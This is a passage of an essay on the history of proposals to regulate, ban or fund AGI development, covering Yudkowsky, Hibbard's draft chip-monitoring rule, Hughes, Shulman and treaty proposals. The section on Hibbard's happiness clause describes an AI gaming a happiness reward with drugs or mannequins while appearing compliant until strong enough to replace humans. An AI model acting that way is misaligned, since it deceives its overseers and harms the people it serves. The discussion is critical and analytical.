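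This can be written as an inequality. Let *b* be the chance that a project following the board's instructions produces a safe AI, *c* the chance that a given project would do so if left alone, and *w* the chance that this project finishes first. The board improves the odds only if

sum of *w* × (*b* − *c*) over the projects worse than the board > sum of *w* × (*c* − *b*) over the projects better than the board.

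This simplifies to the condition that *b* must exceed the average of *c* across all the projects, weighted by each project's chance of finishing first. At least one project must therefore be worse than the board, but that alone is not sufficient.

The table gives an example with invented numbers. Five projects are equally likely to finish first, and any project that follows the board has a 40 per cent chance of producing a safe AI.

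| Project | Chance of safe AI if left alone | Chance under the board | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | −40 |
| B | 70% | 40% | −30 |
| C | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| D | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| E | 10% | 40% | +30 |
| Average | 54% | 40% | −14 |

The board makes the worst project safer but the other four less safe, and the overall chance of a safe outcome falls from 54 to 40 per cent. On these figures, Yudkowsky is right to oppose the board.

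The result changes if the board can stop projects but cannot tell them how to build. If it stops project E and the other four remain equally likely to win, the average rises to 65 per cent. If it mistakenly stops project A, the average falls to 47.5 per cent. Stopping one project at random would, on average, leave the odds unchanged. To improve the odds, a board with only a veto must therefore be better than chance at spotting the reckless projects, and the projects it stops must really stop. It does not need to know more than the average project.

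Yudkowsky considered only a board that imposes its own ideas. Some proposals from later in the period were closer to a veto. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe one that Yampolskiy had put forward with a co-author, for boards like those that oversee medical research at universities. These boards would respond to AGI research with measures ranging from supervision to an outright ban. Such a board might still do damage by delaying good projects or favouring well-connected ones, but not by enforcing a bad design.

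### What a failed ban would do

Yudkowsky, like More and Kurzweil, feared that a ban would stop only responsible projects. The projects that obeyed would be the open ones, including any that published their safety work. He argued that if the law or academic opinion treated all AI research as irresponsible, the most advanced project at any moment would be more likely to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cared less about Friendliness. A ban would also "completely cripple the academic dissemination of Friendly AI", so the people still working on AI would be less likely to hear of the theory.

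He thought delay was dangerous because better computers would keep making AI easier to build, but not easier to make Friendly. Eventually people would be able to build an AI without being able to make it safe. Each year of delay would bring that point closer and make the takeoff faster when AI arrived.

He thought people misjudge this choice because they recoil from accepting any risk. In his example, one policy offers a 5 per cent chance of escaping all danger and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk of extinction. The other carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. The first policy's total risk is 85.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.9), but it may feel better because it offers a chance of complete safety.

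On those figures, a ban would need about a 78 per cent chance of success to be worth attempting. But that threshold depends almost entirely on how much worse a failed ban is than no ban. If failure raised the risk only from 20 to 25 per cent, a ban with more than a 20 per cent chance of success would be worth attempting. Yudkowsky gave reasons to think failure would make things worse, but none to think it would make them several times worse.

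His argument about delay also assumes that the extra years would be wasted. They might be if a ban stopped safety theorists from working too. But a law that stopped people from building powerful systems and left theoretical work alone would give the theorists more time. By his own account, what they lacked was understanding, which does not require faster computers.

He expected a campaign to do harm even if it never changed the law. Public hostility would slow AI research but hardly affect progress in computing, and people would tar Friendly AI "with the same brush" as everything else. Hostility would also hurt nonprofit projects, which depend on donations and, he thought, might be more careful than commercial ones. He conceded that it might hamper careless projects more than careful ones, but he did not expect campaigners to distinguish between them.

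Goertzel and Pitt also thought an unsuccessful ban could be "far riskier than no ban". If countries broke an international ban as often as they had broken the rules on nuclear weapons, development would slow somewhat but move to rogue nations. They weakened this argument elsewhere in the paper by observing that terrorist groups make little use of publicly available dangerous knowledge, apparently because their recruits rarely have the skills to turn it into working technology. The same obstacle could hold back an outlaw AI project, though Goertzel and Pitt stressed that nobody could say by how much.

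### Too early to define, too late to negotiate

Goertzel and Pitt's main argument was that a ban would fail whether governments tried it before or after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that human-level AI was coming soon. The name refers to the Soviet satellite of 1957, whose launch shocked the United States into a space race.

Goertzel and Pitt argued that officials could not say in advance what they were banning, because no clear line separated AGI from the useful narrow AI already in use. Even a workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on a test. Goertzel and Pitt asked at what level of intelligence a government would ban a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot. They imagined officials forcing search engines back to the quality of AltaVista in 1997, or trying to stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing an approved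 statistical formula with something cleverer. They also argued that if one country held back, others would speed up to take its business.

After the Sputnik moment, everyone would know what was at stake, but governments would have too little time to respond. Some countries might ban AGI while others pressed ahead for the economic advantage, and diplomats would negotiate at their usual pace even though progress was unusually rapid. Goertzel and Pitt allowed that if severe technical obstacles remained between the Sputnik moment and real AGI, governments might have time to build a system of treaties like the one for nuclear weapons.

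That exception could be broad. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb, so a treaty on that timetable would need a long gap. A narrower agreement might need much less time, especially if governments had drafted it in advance. Goertzel and Pitt considered a complete ban before the Sputnik moment and a complete ban after it separately, but they did not consider preparing rules beforehand and bringing them into force afterwards.

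Their point about definitions is a serious problem for any law that forbids "AGI". It matters less if the law applies to something officials can measure or recognise, such as the size of the computer or a particular dangerous use. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that policy had slowed nuclear power, and said this was partly because everyone knew what the rules covered.

### Evidence about policy-makers

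Twelve years after Yudkowsky predicted that politicians would mishandle AI, his institute, MIRI, began to test the idea. For *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), the researcher Jonah Sinick looked at how governments had dealt with earlier dangers. He and MIRI listed six features that would make a past case similar to AGI, including an unpredictable arrival time, little prior experience of the threat, a need for global coordination, and strong personal reasons for policy-makers to solve the problem.

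The most useful case was the 2008 financial crisis, which Sinick thought offered a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would handle AI successfully. The crisis hurt a very wide range of people, including many in power, yet those in power failed to see it coming and prevent it. Officials had ignored warnings about excessive borrowing, and some risks had gone unaddressed because no existing agency was responsible for them.

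Sinick relied mainly on one book about the crisis, by the economist Alan Blinder, which listed lax regulation among the causes. The case is therefore evidence that governments may do too little, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's main fear, that they will rush to impose harmful rules.

Sinick's other cases gave mixed evidence. Policy-makers seemed to have made many poor decisions before and during the Cuban missile crisis, but they may have acted surprisingly quickly once scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. MIRI described the work on both cases as very shallow and said that it could not yet draw confident conclusions about its main questions, so in 2013 it did not regard the incompetence of policy-makers as established.

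Sotala and Yampolskiy added that even well-informed lawmakers might pass a law that served particular business interests, because interest groups influence legislation and many of them would gain from either speeding up or holding back AGI. They also warned that regulation may achieve little if developers obey the letter of the rules but privately dismiss the danger.

In the more recent essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock agree that regulating AI well will be unusually difficult and note that past attempts to regulate new technologies have often gone wrong, but they do not conclude that governments should stay out. LawAI, a legal research institute, presents the essay as a case for "radical efforts to preserve optionality", meaning that governments should preserve their ability to act later.

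### Selective support

Yudkowsky recommended what he called selective support, which meant choosing the technology you want to arrive first and helping it along. He said this was "almost always" the best way to influence the relative speed of technologies. A campaign for a law achieves nothing until it has enough political power to pass it, whereas the first donation to a good project has some effect at once, and each further supporter adds to it.

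The Singularity Institute aimed to persuade other projects to adopt its theory as well as to run its own project. It also wanted Friendly AI to be built before advanced nanotechnology. Yudkowsky reasoned that a Friendly AI could help people manage the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas safe nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safe.

Goertzel and Pitt reached a similar conclusion from an argument about hardware. They argued that the same ideas for building AGI would produce slower progress in 2012 than ten years later, when researchers would have faster computers and better tools. They therefore wanted serious work to begin early, so that theories of AI ethics could develop alongside the systems before people with little interest in ethics could succeed by brute force. They presented this as a reason for their own work on OpenCog.

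Selective support avoids the problems of enforcement, but its supporters have to know which kinds of progress reduce risk, and Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that people disagree about this. Better communication networks might help a hostile AI spread, or they might be harder to attack. AGI research might be too dangerous to pursue before anyone knows which designs are safe, or it might be safest to pursue early, as Goertzel and Pitt believed.

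Selective support can also backfire, because money and enthusiasm for Friendly AI may speed up AI in general. A discovery that helps a careful project can also help its rivals. Selective support also does nothing to slow a careless project that is already ahead. Like the argument about the most able researchers, the strategy works only if the people who care most about safety either lead the field or persuade those who do.

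### Public money instead of rules

McGinnis wanted the government to provide the support. He agreed that officials did not know enough to write clear requirements for a friendly AI project. They could not even define the goal well enough to offer a prize for reaching it. He proposed that they fund friendly AI as a research field, the way the National Institutes of Health fund medicine. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that seemed likely both to advance AI and to include suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and cheap and grow only if it proved useful.

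McGinnis noted that this set him apart from the Singularity Institute, which seemed to him to want the government to stay out of AI entirely. He thought friendly AI needed public money to gain momentum against less friendly kinds. He also hoped that AI would improve government by analysing the risks of other new technologies early enough for officials to act. On this view, slowing AI down would deprive regulators of a tool they would need.

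His panels look much like the committees of distinguished scientists that Yudkowsky distrusted, but their mistakes would do less harm. A regulator can force a bad theory on every project, but a panel that funded one would waste only its own budget, and other researchers could ignore it. The panel would still have some power over the field, because researchers tend to work on whatever attracts funding. But that power depends on funding, so the government could not use grants to impose safeguards on a rich company that did not need the money.

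McGinnis could accept that gap because he thought the danger was manageable. He believed people exaggerated the threat by imagining that machines would share human ambitions. He thought an AI indifferent to human welfare was a more likely problem, and that programmers could fix it fairly easily by making the AI give weight to human values. Yudkowsky agreed that people were wrong to expect human ambitions in machines, but he regarded getting an AI to value what humans value as a deep and unsolved problem. If Yudkowsky was right, a small grants programme would be a weak response.

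McGinnis made the case again in 2017, after Elon Musk urged American state governors to set up bodies to regulate AI. In Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he still called for grants for friendly AI, but put more weight on the danger that China would overtake the United States. He wrote that slowing AI down and having the government direct and restrict it were "much the same thing". A rule that requires a safety test may well cause some delay, but how much depends on the test, and the delay helps foreign rivals only if they are close enough behind to use it.

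## The case for regulation in the same years

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that only government regulation could make the Singularity safe. On 9 May 2003 he posted his critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines to SL4 and a second mailing list for AGI researchers. He argued about it with Yudkowsky and others for the next three weeks. By the end he had written a rule for a government to enforce, which Yudkowsky said no advocate of regulation had ever done.

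### Who would own the machines

Hibbard agreed that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas and that many of them would want AI to serve everyone, but he doubted that they would keep control of their ideas. They would publish them, sell them or develop them on an employer's payroll, or a government might seize them, as had happened with cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would then run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations", not on the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. Companies would give their AIs the goal of making profits, and governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power. He most feared AIs that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people, and expected only wealthy organisations to operate them.

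If Hibbard was right, both halves of the case against regulation were weaker. A government could find a five-billion-dollar computer, and the good character of the brightest researchers, on which Yudkowsky relied, would matter little if their employers chose the goals. Hibbard wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules on it, much as governments already regulated cars, household chemicals and pollution. He thought politicians would create one only if a strong public movement made them.

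Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied within a day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was that somebody would do it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values fair to the whole species, and he found it hard to believe that such a person would use that knowledge for something as "small and mean" as profit. Anyone who lacked it would lose control of the AI, whatever they had told it to want, so people who fought over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

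He did agree that the largest computers were the most dangerous, though for a different reason. With "truly insane amounts of computing power", people who did not know what they were doing might build a working AI by trial and error, but nobody could make it Friendly that way.

This concession helps the case for regulation more than Yudkowsky allowed. If the danger comes from people who run enormous computers without understanding AI, limiting the size of computers reduces it whatever the owners' motives. Inspectors could check compliance by counting processors, which doesn't require understanding minds. Falling hardware prices would eventually make the limit ineffective, but it would delay the danger.

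Yudkowsky was thinking of a different kind of rule, one that tells researchers how to build a safe AI. He could imagine rules simple enough for someone without deep understanding to follow safely, but he could not write them and suspected that they might not exist. He also wrote that there was "no way" to make somebody build a Friendly AI against their will.

### Six assumptions

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's politics rested on a mistaken picture of AI. He listed six assumptions behind it and rejected them all. Hibbard (2003) answered them one by one on 11 May.

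| Assumption that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He had never said "short-term", since intelligence involves understanding long-term effects |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Power depends on algorithms too, but powerful organisations will always get hold of the essential ones |
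| There is no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI | He had not assumed this, and his book discussed how AIs would evolve |
| AI morality is an easy problem, and anyone can make an AI that does anything | He had never said that building a safe AI was easy |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | People already expect them to do this for nuclear power |
| Officials can identify choices about an AI that matter to society, and the public's stake in those choices outweighs the greater competence of the builders | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people |

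Hibbard denied several of the assumptions, so the list is a poor guide to his beliefs, but it does show what each man's argument required. Inspectors are of little use unless they can judge a design, and the comparison with nuclear power made this look easier than it was for AI. Engineers in 2003 could calculate what a reactor would do if its cooling failed, but nobody could do the same for an AI that did not yet exist.

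Hibbard was more hopeful because he had a simpler theory of AI. He thought of an AI as a set of values, a learning process for satisfying them, and a model of the world that predicts the results of its actions. An inspector would read the values and check that the rest worked accurately. The institute wanted to build safety into the way an AI reflects on its own goals, which leaves no single part to inspect. Hibbard later added that designers would have to convince the regulators, many of whom would be very clever. That would block a project whose designers could not explain it, but the regulators might still approve a flawed design if its designers argued for it persuasively.

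### A disagreement about speed

Ben Goertzel, who took part in the discussion, thought the argument was mainly about whether takeoff would be soft or hard. In a message that Hibbard quoted on 26 May, Goertzel wrote that government regulation and careful peer review might be relevant if takeoff was soft, while much of what the institute said applied better to a hard takeoff. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff" and did not find that very reassuring.

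Hibbard expected machine intelligence to rise sharply, but only years or decades after the first intelligent machines, which might themselves be decades away. He thought no project at the time was making real progress on connecting words to experience. In his view, a machine could not reason about horses, for example, until it had connected the word with their sight, sound, smell and touch. Even then, a superintelligent machine would need long experience to develop good judgement, just as higher animals generally take longer to mature. He was roughly right about the date, but language models later learned to reason about horses largely from text, so he was wrong about the obstacle.

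Hibbard also argued that a very fast takeoff would make regulation irrelevant, since any law would come too late. If there was time to react, he expected people to do so. Science fiction had prepared them to be frightened, and once machines began to surprise them, politicians would no more leave AI unregulated than they would nuclear power. Hibbard was therefore planning for the futures in which a law could help, while Yudkowsky planned for the most dangerous one. Either is a reasonable way for a person to choose a project, but a government has to prepare for more than one future, and Yudkowsky gave it no reason to neglect slower takeoffs.

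Hibbard did not want Congress to act in 2003 because he thought regulation would be counterproductive while nobody had built anything close to real intelligence. He meant his rule to be ready for later, an option that Goertzel and Pitt would overlook.

### Why regulate what you cannot ban?

Hibbard considered three possible policies, which were prohibiting AI, leaving it alone, and regulating it. He thought prohibition was impossible because AI would keep creating wealth and sparing people work, so politicians could never agree on where to stop, and because nobody could prevent outlaw projects without halting technological progress worldwide. He therefore accepted most of the futility argument against Joy. But he put the probability of an unsafe result without regulation "close to 1.0". He gave reasons to worry about the motives of companies and armies, but none that justified a figure so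 close to certainty.

A regulator would also have to deal with outlaws. Hibbard answered that a ban must hold forever, while regulation need last only until the lawful projects have built a safe AI, which can then deal with the outlaws. Suppose a lawful project needs ten years and an outlaw, slowed by the need to hide, needs fifteen. Under regulation, the safe AI is ready five years before the outlaw finishes. A ban on everyone would stop the lawful project too, so it would fail in the fifteenth year. Hibbard's plan is close to Yudkowsky's own, with government projects in place of the institute.

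Regulation works only if the lawful projects are faster. Critics on the list raised More's objection that rules hold back only the people who obey them. Hibbard replied that an outlaw would have to hide its computers, designers and network use, while a government could spend almost without limit. He noted that the federal budget was $2.3 trillion a year and that the world spent $3 trillion on information technology, and he could imagine a safe AI project on that scale. This is a good answer if advanced AI is expensive.

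He had less to offer on foreign countries, which he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that dictatorships would continue to disappear, and that democracies would learn to work together and, being richer, would get there first.

### The draft rule

On 26 May Yudkowsky posed a challenge that he said no advocate of AI regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The advocate also had to believe that a government's attempt to enforce it would make a safe Singularity more likely. Hibbard answered three days later, after admitting that he had no experience of law or politics and that professionals would have to improve on his attempt.

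His rule applied to any machine that learns, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time, and that can perform at least *N* mathematical operations a second. Such a machine must start with human happiness as the only thing it is rewarded for. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that program would supply the reward. He guessed that *N* should be about 10¹⁵, high enough to exclude ordinary computing but low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a person. The rule would not cover most weather models because they do not learn. Owners of other harmless systems could apply for exemptions, and inspectors would check how they used the systems. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

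He described a strict and a less strict way to enforce it. Under the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the limit. The project could include private contractors and several competing designs, and its huge resources would tempt talented people away from illegal work. Under the less strict version, the government would also license outside projects and place inspectors inside their design teams. In both cases, the national academies of engineering and science would oversee reviews of every design. Treaties would forbid military use of learning machines above the limit, and international bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, would coordinate the inspections.

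Hibbard proposed to start the search for illegal projects at the chip factories. Computer chips were everywhere, he wrote, "but chip factories aren't". Some companies already wanted to use this concentration to build copyright protection into every chip. Hibbard opposed that plan but wanted to use the same method to enforce AI regulation. Chips above a certain power would detect when somebody had joined them into a large cluster working on a single problem, and would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. A government could also forbid open sales of such chips and supply them only to inspected computing centres. He thought home users would hardly notice, because they needed fast chips mainly for pictures and sound.

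The police would look for people as well. An ambitious project needs many experts, and they feud, take bribes and inform on each other. Hibbard said that "we all love to root for the little garage-shop operations", but he thought machine intelligence would almost certainly appear first in a place like the supercomputer centre he gave as an example, which could do 4 × 10¹³ operations a second. His limit was 25 times higher, so the rule would not have applied to that centre.

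### Gaps in the hardware controls

Hibbard set the power at which a chip needed a monitor at *N* ÷ *M*, where *N* was the forbidden total and *M* was 1,000 or 10,000, giving a threshold of 10¹² or 10¹¹ operations a second. Someone could reach the forbidden total with about 1,000 chips just under the higher threshold, or about 10,000 just under the lower one. The resulting cluster would be illegal, but none of its chips would have a monitor to report it. Raising *M* would force anyone evading the rule to buy more chips, but it would also put monitors in more ordinary computers. At *M* = 10,000, a monitor would be required even in a home computer chip capable of 10¹² operations a second, which Hibbard considered ample for home use.

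One of Hibbard's "wild cards" shows the same gap. He imagined Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hiring brilliant designers to work in a remote province of Kazakhstan. A PlayStation 2 could do about 6 billion operations a second, far too few to need a monitor, but about 160,000 of them could in theory reach 10¹⁵ operations a second. At around $200 each, they would cost about $32 million. In practice, slow connections between the consoles would waste much of their power, and somebody might well notice the order, but the chip monitors would still miss the project.

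In another wild card, Goertzel's project Novamente reached human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations a second, one ten-thousandth of the limit. In a third, a technology such as quantum computing let anyone with $100 million make devices capable of 10³⁰ operations a second. Hibbard concluded that no plan could meet every contingency, and that governments would have to adapt as they went. That is reasonable, but a limit written into a statute is hard to change. A single data-centre chip now exceeds the limit Hibbard proposed for a whole machine.

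The limit also applies to a computer's speed, which is the wrong quantity for some purposes. A machine just under 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year, and one half as fast performs the same number in two years. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still do as much computing as someone who exceeded it, by running a slower machine for longer. Some current laws avoid this problem by counting the total operations used to train a model.

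A government could repair these faults by putting monitors in weaker chips, revising the number every year or counting total operations. Hibbard had found something that officials could measure, and there were few factories to watch. Yudkowsky and McGinnis considered this part of the problem hopeless.

### The happiness clause

The clause about values is much weaker. Yudkowsky attacked it the same day, in a message that Hibbard quoted in his reply. He argued that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness could drug everybody into euphoria, or fill space with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that its program scored as happy people. The AI would seem to work as long as it was too weak to replace humans, or calculated that it would lose a fight with them.

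Hibbard replied that no intelligent mind would be so crude. He said an intelligent mind would learn from experience that people are happy when they have families, friends, freedom and useful work, and unhappy when they are lonely, hungry or addicted to drugs. He wrote that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, and that it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

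His reply does not answer the objection. He would reject the doll because he cares about his wife, and her voice is only evidence of how she feels. An AI built to his rule would be rewarded for the evidence itself. Greater intelligence would make the problem worse, because an AI with a better model of the world would be better able to predict that mannequins produce the same reward more easily and reliably.

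The fault also undermines enforcement. An inspector inside the design team would find the required reward program, see the AI making people happy, and approve it. Hibbard also relied on the lawful AI to deal with outlaws after the Singularity, so his plan depended on that AI being safe. Yudkowsky later criticised the idea in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) told Hibbard that he had singled him out from the many researchers who made similar mistakes because Hibbard had published his. In 2012 Hibbard published a note called *The error in my 2001 VisFiles column*, about an article from the year he first proposed the idea.

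This is the strongest evidence from the period in support of Yudkowsky's fear of bad technical rules. An intelligent, well-meaning expert had tried to write a safety standard and had produced one that might have been fatal. Yudkowsky added that he was not inclined to pass regulations, but that if he were, he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture, because rewarding an AI this way was "invariably fatal". Hibbard retorted that such a ban would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence". Each man would have outlawed the other's approach, and because reinforcement learning, the method in dispute, is now a standard part of how companies train frontier models, either law would have had large effects that its author could not foresee.

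The objection applies only to the draft's happiness clause. A government could leave that clause out and still license large computers and put inspectors in the laboratories. It would then need some other test of safety, or it could use the licences only to limit the number and pace of projects.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard ended by arguing about democracy. Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard compared the institute's attitude to that of the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to act for humanity while holding ordinary people in contempt. He thought people resist changes forced on them, and that a public that had never consented might react violently to an AI that grew quickly but did not immediately remove human governments. An informed public was therefore part of his idea of safety, whether or not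 his rule could work.

### James Hughes and the argument for moderation

Three years later, Hibbard was still nearly alone among singularitarians in arguing for regulation. In *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) complained that the first Singularity Summit had no speaker who would argue for regulating intelligent machines. Kurzweil was pessimistic about regulating AI because he thought a greater intelligence would always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. The environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted a total ban on the new technologies, which Hibbard thought both shameful and impossible. Hibbard also submitted *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asking whether the institute intended to build an AI that would take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone would enforce its design except through government. The question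 was fair, because a voluntary safe design protects people only if the builders who choose it build AI first.

Hibbard suggested inviting James Hughes, a policy scholar at Trinity College in Connecticut who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Hughes (2006) replied that the discussion of superintelligence had neglected regulation. He argued on tactical grounds that people who wanted the technology to go ahead should expect calls for complete prohibition and propose moderate rules first. Unlike More and Kurzweil, who had treated regulation largely as a threat to progress, Hughes saw it as a way to protect progress from a frightened public.

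Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, agreed with Joy about the dangers but rejected his remedy. He argued that no government had ever found it politically possible to ban a whole technology that also had peaceful uses. A ban would stop research on defences, including vaccines against engineered diseases, while rogue states continued theirs. It would also deprive people of protection from natural disasters and epidemics. Hughes did not trust scientists or individual countries to regulate themselves, though he thought professional codes might gain time.

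Hughes wanted international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories, backed by penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. He acknowledged that the precedents were poor. The United States and Russia had refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections of nuclear sites in their treaties of the early 1990s. The convention on biological weapons provided no means of investigation, and in 2001 the Bush administration had rejected efforts to add some, partly to protect commercial and military secrets. Hughes found a more encouraging model in trade law. Agreements on copyright and patents require governments to stop their own companies from breaking the rules, or face sanctions. Rich countries enforced those agreements because powerful industries wanted them to, but nobody had a comparable commercial interest in preventing an AI catastrophe.

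On AI, Hughes took nearly the opposite view to Hibbard. He wrote that the idea of a "facility" was "completely irrelevant" to AI research, so surveillance would have to cover the world's information networks. He suggested that the groups already fighting computer viruses could watch for signs of machines developing wills of their own. This would catch an AI only after somebody had built it and let it onto a network, which is late even in a soft takeoff.

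Another of Hughes's arguments recalls Hibbard's. To people who feared that regulation would stifle invention, Hughes replied that most innovation in the twentieth century had come from large academic, corporate and military laboratories working under regulation, not from entrepreneurs' garages. If AI followed the same pattern, it would be developed in facilities after all. Hughes also described a proposal by the biologist George Church to control machines that make DNA. Manufacturers would fit them with electronic locators, program them to refuse dangerous sequences and sell them only to approved laboratories. Hibbard had proposed almost the same thing for chips, but Hughes did not extend the idea to computers.

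### Would states agree?

The proposals for treaties faced the objection that countries compete. Shulman (2009), who was part of the Singularity Institute's circle, addressed this objection in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*. He noted that supporters of the Singularity hypothesis expected competition between jurisdictions to make regulation fail, and that they sometimes cited the spread of nuclear weapons. He set out to show how AI differed from the nuclear case.

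Two years later, Shulman and Stuart Armstrong explained in a paper why the differences matter. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Even with spies inside the American project, the Soviet Union took four years to catch up. Shulman and Armstrong argued that if AI greatly accelerated all other research, a lead of a few months could leave rivals many technological generations behind. The leader might then be able to disarm them safely, even if they had nuclear weapons. The United States could not have disarmed its rivals as easily during its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s.

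Shulman and Armstrong also pointed out that the leader would enjoy most of the benefits, while an accident would threaten everyone. Suppose that ten states are racing, and that each can raise its chance of winning by five percentage points if it skips safety work, but doing so adds one point to the risk of global catastrophe. A state that thinks victory is about as good as catastrophe is bad will skip the work. If all ten skip it, none gains an advantage, but the risk rises by ten points. Every state would be better off with an agreement that made all of them do the safety work. The numbers in this example are invented, but its structure is the one they describe.

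But the same stakes make cheating more attractive. A state that signs the agreement and secretly skips the work gets the five points while its rivals hold back. So the argument shows that governments would have good reason to want a verifiable treaty, but less reason to trust one without verification.

Shulman thought AI itself might help with verification. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he suggested that limited AI systems could sift the results of mass surveillance for signs of forbidden projects. Later machines might inspect everything in a laboratory but be able to report only violations. That would address the fear of exposing secrets, which had blocked inspections of missiles and germ laboratories. But rival governments would first need a machine that they all trusted not to leak, lie or hide a flaw, and building one is much of the problem that the treaty is supposed to allow time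 to solve.

### A treaty for dangerous technologies

Grant Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, tried to design the treaty. *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* covered bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI together, as Joy had. Wilson found that international law left countries more or less free to develop all three without practical safeguards. He considered only bioengineering an immediate danger. In 2011, scientists had engineered a bird flu virus that spread easily between ferrets, and amateurs could order custom DNA online. He expected AI to become dangerous later.

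Wilson based his treaty on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act against a grave danger before they have proof of it. The treaty would set up a body of experts to decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research. If there was, member states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it for a time, according to Sotala and Yampolskiy. Other provisions covered ethical oversight of researchers, monitoring of abuses and review of scientific publications. Wilson did not want to leave judgements about risk to the scientists doing the work. He cited the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, whose opponents had gone to court because they feared it might destroy the world. The courts struggled to consider such an unlikely and technical danger, and the scientists who assessed the risk had a stake in the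 answer.

The treaty avoids one difficulty that Goertzel and Pitt had raised, since diplomats need not define AGI in advance. It leaves that difficulty to the experts, who might not agree on a finding in time. The experts would also need to know the field well without depending on it for their careers, and few such people existed in 2013.

Wilson and a colleague, Seth Baum, next considered who might bring the treaty about. In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, published by Hughes's institute, Wilson and Baum (2013) looked at the United Nations Environment Programme, which had helped to start the process behind the climate treaties. They noted that AI seemed to fall outside the programme's mandate and suggested that a new international body might be the best option.

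### The verdict of the 2014 survey

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy reviewed all these proposals in a survey that appeared online in December 2014. They called Wilson's possibly the most detailed so far. They wrote that Hibbard had not gone into much detail, but they cited a 2005 paper of his and overlooked the 2003 draft rule. They also described a proposal by the judge Richard Posner, under which a federal board would review research projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival.

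Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation unlikely in the near future because most academics saw no serious threat from AGI. They also noted that governments had found it very hard to cooperate on nuclear disarmament and climate change, and that mass surveillance would be ethically troubling and unpopular. Even so, they wrote that they were "generally supportive of regulation, though the most effective regulatory approach remains unclear". They supported it because governments had successfully regulated many technologies by international agreement, and because an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes.

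The second reason is the more important one. If a race is very dangerous, a rule with a modest chance of slowing it is worth trying, as long as the attempt does not make the race worse. Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledged that regulation might make it worse, because a country that limits its own research gives its rivals a reason to speed up.

Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishing AGI. McKibben had cited societies that gave up a technology, including China, which abandoned ocean voyages in the 1400s, and Japan, which abandoned firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that neither change had lasted, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War. They added that Western countries had given up the pesticide DDT and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, but those had reasonable substitutes, and AGI probably would not. They knew of no general-purpose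 technology that humanity had given up for good.

Their survey mistakenly grouped restrictions on hardware with outright bans and dismissed both on the grounds that nobody permanently abandons a general technology. That argument counts against Anthony Berglas's plan to destroy existing processors. It has little bearing on controls on the chip factories Gwern Branwen discussed, which a government could use to slow or license AI without abandoning computers. Hibbard had treated such controls as a means of enforcing regulation, and the survey might have judged them more fairly if it had done the same.

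### Governments as builders and regulators

Brian Tomasik, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, doubted in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) that governments would stop at regulation. He thought the American military would at some point confiscate an advanced project from a company like Google, unless the military was already ahead in secret. He thought governments might also impose moratoria on private development once they understood the problem. In his view, a race between a few governments could easily be safer than one among a dozen private developers, who might be unable to coordinate.

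Tomasik acknowledged the evidence against cooperation. The political scientist Ted Greenwood had concluded in 1986 that no arms control agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it really wanted and could have developed in time. When the philosopher David Chalmers discussed AI at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get it first. In favor of cooperation, Tomasik cited the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Those bans cover particular weapons, so they are better precedents for forbidding certain uses of AI than for halting research.

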